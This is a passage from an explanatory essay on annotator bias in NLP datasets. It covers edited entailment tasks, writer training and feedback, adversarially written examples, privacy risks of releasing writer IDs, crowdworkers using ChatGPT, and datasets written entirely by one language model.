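Editing the premise removed most of the hypothesis-only model's advantage over guessing, which would score about 33%. It also greatly weakened the link between negation and contradiction, which was strong in the original task, where 231 of the 255 hypotheses containing "never" were contradictions. The contrasting-premise task had only two labels, so guessing would score 50%. The hypothesis-only model scored 62.4% on a comparable sample of MNLI.

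But all four changes made the data less useful for preliminary training. Bowman and colleagues suggest that the artifacts are a tolerable side effect of the creativity that open-ended tasks encourage, and that the new tasks may be better for collecting test data than training data.

Part of the improvement may come from practice. The researchers ran the five tasks one after another with a team of 19 annotators and kept giving feedback that discouraged predictable patterns, so people who worked on the later tasks had received more of this feedback. The experiment also can't separate personal habits from shared ones, because it didn't test on new writers. Its datasets would suit such a test, since about ten people wrote each one.

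Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, had crowdworkers label sentence pairs instead of writing them. Software made the pairs by finding similar sentences in news articles or Wikipedia, or by translating foreign sentences that matched English ones. The sentences were written before any label existed, so their writers couldn't have adapted their style to it. The same budget paid for about 3,000 examples written by crowdworkers or about twice as many that they only labelled.

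In the automatically matched news pairs, words such as "never" and "no" were no longer the strongest clues to contradiction, but a model could more easily use another artifact, word overlap, to guess the label. The premise and hypothesis shared 46.6% of their distinct words on average when the label was entailment and about 22% otherwise, compared with 23.5% and about 18% in the written news examples.

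On most of the new sets, hypothesis-only models did no better than always choosing the most common label. Vania and colleagues caution that these results may not be informative, because the training sets were small. Averaged across nine test sets, RoBERTa models given both sentences scored 48.7% to 53.8% after training on the automatic pairs, and 53.6% and 56.6% after training on the two written sets. Training RoBERTa on the automatic pairs before five other tasks lowered its average score on those tasks by 3.7 to 5.3 points, while training it on the written pairs first changed the score by less than one point. There was no such difference with BERT.

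### Training and selecting the writers

Nangia and colleagues kept the writing task the same and varied how they managed the writers. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to four groups, each of which wrote about 1,500 multiple-choice questions on short passages. The baseline group only wrote questions, while the justification group also explained each one. The other two groups went through a tutorial and three rounds of practice, with feedback and selection after each round. Experts graded the work in one of these groups, and promoted crowdworkers did most of the grading in the other.

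The table covers the questions on which every checker agreed. RoBERTa had trained on a different reading test.

| Group | Cost per question | People's accuracy | RoBERTa's accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $1.75 | 99.1% | 92.1% | 7.0 |
| Justification | $2.00 | 98.7% | 93.2% | 5.5 |
| Feedback from crowdworkers | $5.00 | 98.6% | 88.9% | 9.7 |
| Feedback from experts | $3.76 | 99.3% | 85.4% | 13.9 |

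Asking writers to explain their questions didn't make the questions harder for the model. Many writers reused the same explanation or gave trivial reasons. Feedback from experts produced the hardest questions, and a model that saw the passage and options but not the question scored lowest on them. Nangia and colleagues take the low score as a sign that such feedback may also reduce artifacts.

RoBERTa had not trained on any of these writers' questions, so its scores reflect general difficulty and shared shortcuts, not personal habits. The researchers did try to keep a few people from dominating the final round by qualifying enough people for it.

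### Writing against a model

Another approach is to reward writers for examples that a model gets wrong. For *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected three sets of hypotheses about ten paragraphs, each over 20 rounds with 104 to 121 writers. Writers saw no model for the first set, tried to fool a fixed model for the second, and tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained on the new data after every round for the third. The only labels were entailed and not entailed.

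| Model the writers faced | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Share of the more common label | Advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 58.5% | 16.9 |
| Fixed | 69.3% | 56.3% | 13.0 |
| Retrained each round | 69.7% | 54.6% | 15.1 |

Wallace and colleagues conclude from the first column of figures that writing against a model leaves fewer artifacts, but the labels in those sets were also more balanced, which makes guessing harder. The hypothesis-only model's advantage over always choosing the more common label shrank by 3.9 points when writers faced a fixed model and by 1.8 when they faced a retrained one. The last column is approximate because the label shares are for the complete sets, and the researchers cut two of them to equal size before this test.

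The stronger evidence comes from a test set by eight researchers who had written no training examples, so a model couldn't gain by recognising the writers. After 20 rounds, the model trained on examples written to fool a model that was retrained each round made 26% fewer errors on this set than the one trained on ordinary examples. The advantage didn't extend to HANS or to part of MNLI, and each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

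Retraining the filter models could counter writers' personal habits. A fixed model hasn't been trained on the current writers' questions, but a retrained one can learn a phrase that someone keeps using and start answering that person's questions correctly, so the writer has to try something else. For this reason, StrategyQA's filter included three models that the researchers retrained after every 1,000 questions, along with five fixed ones. Together they rejected more than half of the questions people wrote, but StrategyQA's description doesn't isolate how much the retrained models contributed.

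People can also develop habits that fool a model. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) worked as a team of three to write 100 questions meant to fool a fixed model. When one of them worked alone, the share of questions that fooled the model rose from 0 to 61% over four sessions. They learned, for example, that the model tended to give short answers, so they asked for the "full location" of a story. Each successful question took one person about 26 minutes, and they describe many of these questions as unnatural.

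They recommend that writers keep a list of strategies that work. That would save time but also encourage everyone to write the same kind of question. Writing against a model also doesn't seem to remove the influence of individual writers, since in Adversarial NLI the gap on exclusive writers appeared only after training on the other writers' examples.

### The privacy cost of publishing IDs

Other researchers can repeat these tests only if they know which examples have the same writer, but releasing writer IDs also lets anyone collect everything a person wrote for a dataset. Chen and colleagues found that a person who is hard to recognise from one annotation can be easy to recognise from 50. An outsider who has other text by a crowdworker could use the same method to look for that person's work in a dataset.

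The consequences depend on what else the dataset records. Malaviya and colleagues, for instance, collected keystrokes, working times and scores on reasoning tests, which annotators might not want linked to them. Publishing a worker's ID from the crowdsourcing platform is riskier still, because the same ID identifies them across projects. Vania and colleagues released anonymised IDs instead. Giving each worker a new random code in every dataset prevents simple matching across datasets, but it doesn't hide their writing style.

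A safer option is to divide the writers into five or ten groups and publish only the group number. Other researchers could still build annotator-disjoint splits, but they couldn't collect one person's text or test individual writers. With only 29 writers, as in StrategyQA, even five groups would have about six people each, offering limited protection. A fixed annotator-disjoint split gives users much of the benefit without publishing any IDs.

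### Crowdworkers who use language models

Splitting by annotator works only if the person behind each ID wrote the text. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 crowdworkers $1 per summary of a medical abstract and received 46 different summaries. They had trained a detector on earlier human summaries and on 320 that ChatGPT wrote for the same task. The detector classified 21 of the 46 (46%) as machine-written at a 50% probability threshold, and 15 (33%) at a 98% threshold. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 31–61% and 20–45%.

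The researchers also recorded copying and pasting. People typed five summaries without pasting, and the detector, at the stricter setting, classified all five as human. Thirteen pasted summaries shared little text with the original abstract, and the detector classified 10 of them as machine-written. Both results fit the estimate, though the numbers are small. Other tasks might have a lower rate, because summarising is easy to hand over to a chatbot. But the summaries date from June 2023, and language models have since become much better and more widely used.

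If two people paste in text from the same chatbot, their examples have different annotator IDs but the same writer. An annotator-disjoint split may then put one person's examples in the training set and the other's in the test set, so the model can still benefit from learning the chatbot's habits. If one chatbot wrote a third of a dataset, its share would be larger than even that of the top OpenBookQA writer.

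### When one model writes the whole dataset

Researchers can also have a language model write the examples instead of crowdworkers. Vania and colleagues raised this possibility in 2020 but warned that it could add a major source of bias that would be hard to diagnose. They also noted that the model would still need examples written by crowdworkers to learn from.

A dataset generated by a single model is the extreme case of concentrated authorship. If writer A from the earlier example wrote every question, a model that always picked the longer option would be right 80% of the time without having to recognise the writer, because all of A's habits would be properties of the dataset.

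With only one writer, the tests for annotator bias would find nothing. The writer's identity Z never varies, so I(Y;Z|X) is zero however strongly the writer's habits predict the answer. Adding the writer's ID can't improve the score, and no annotator-disjoint split is possible. Under the design effect with a ρ of 0.05, a test set of any size carries no more information about other writers' questions than 20 independent questions would.

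Using several models would help if their writing styles differed, since researchers could then train on some models' text and test on another's. At least one model has a recognisable style. Veselovsky and colleagues' detector distinguished ChatGPT's summaries from human ones with 99% accuracy, and with 97% accuracy on abstracts it had not seen in training. The researchers attribute this to a lack of diversity in ChatGPT's writing. But their experiment included only one language model, so it can't show whether a detector could tell ChatGPT's text from another chatbot's.

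If models do share habits, a model that wrote none of the training data is still a less independent test writer than a new person. Researchers should therefore store the model's name and version and the prompt with each example, as they would an annotator ID. They should also include a test set written by people who had no part in the training data, as Wallace and colleagues did.
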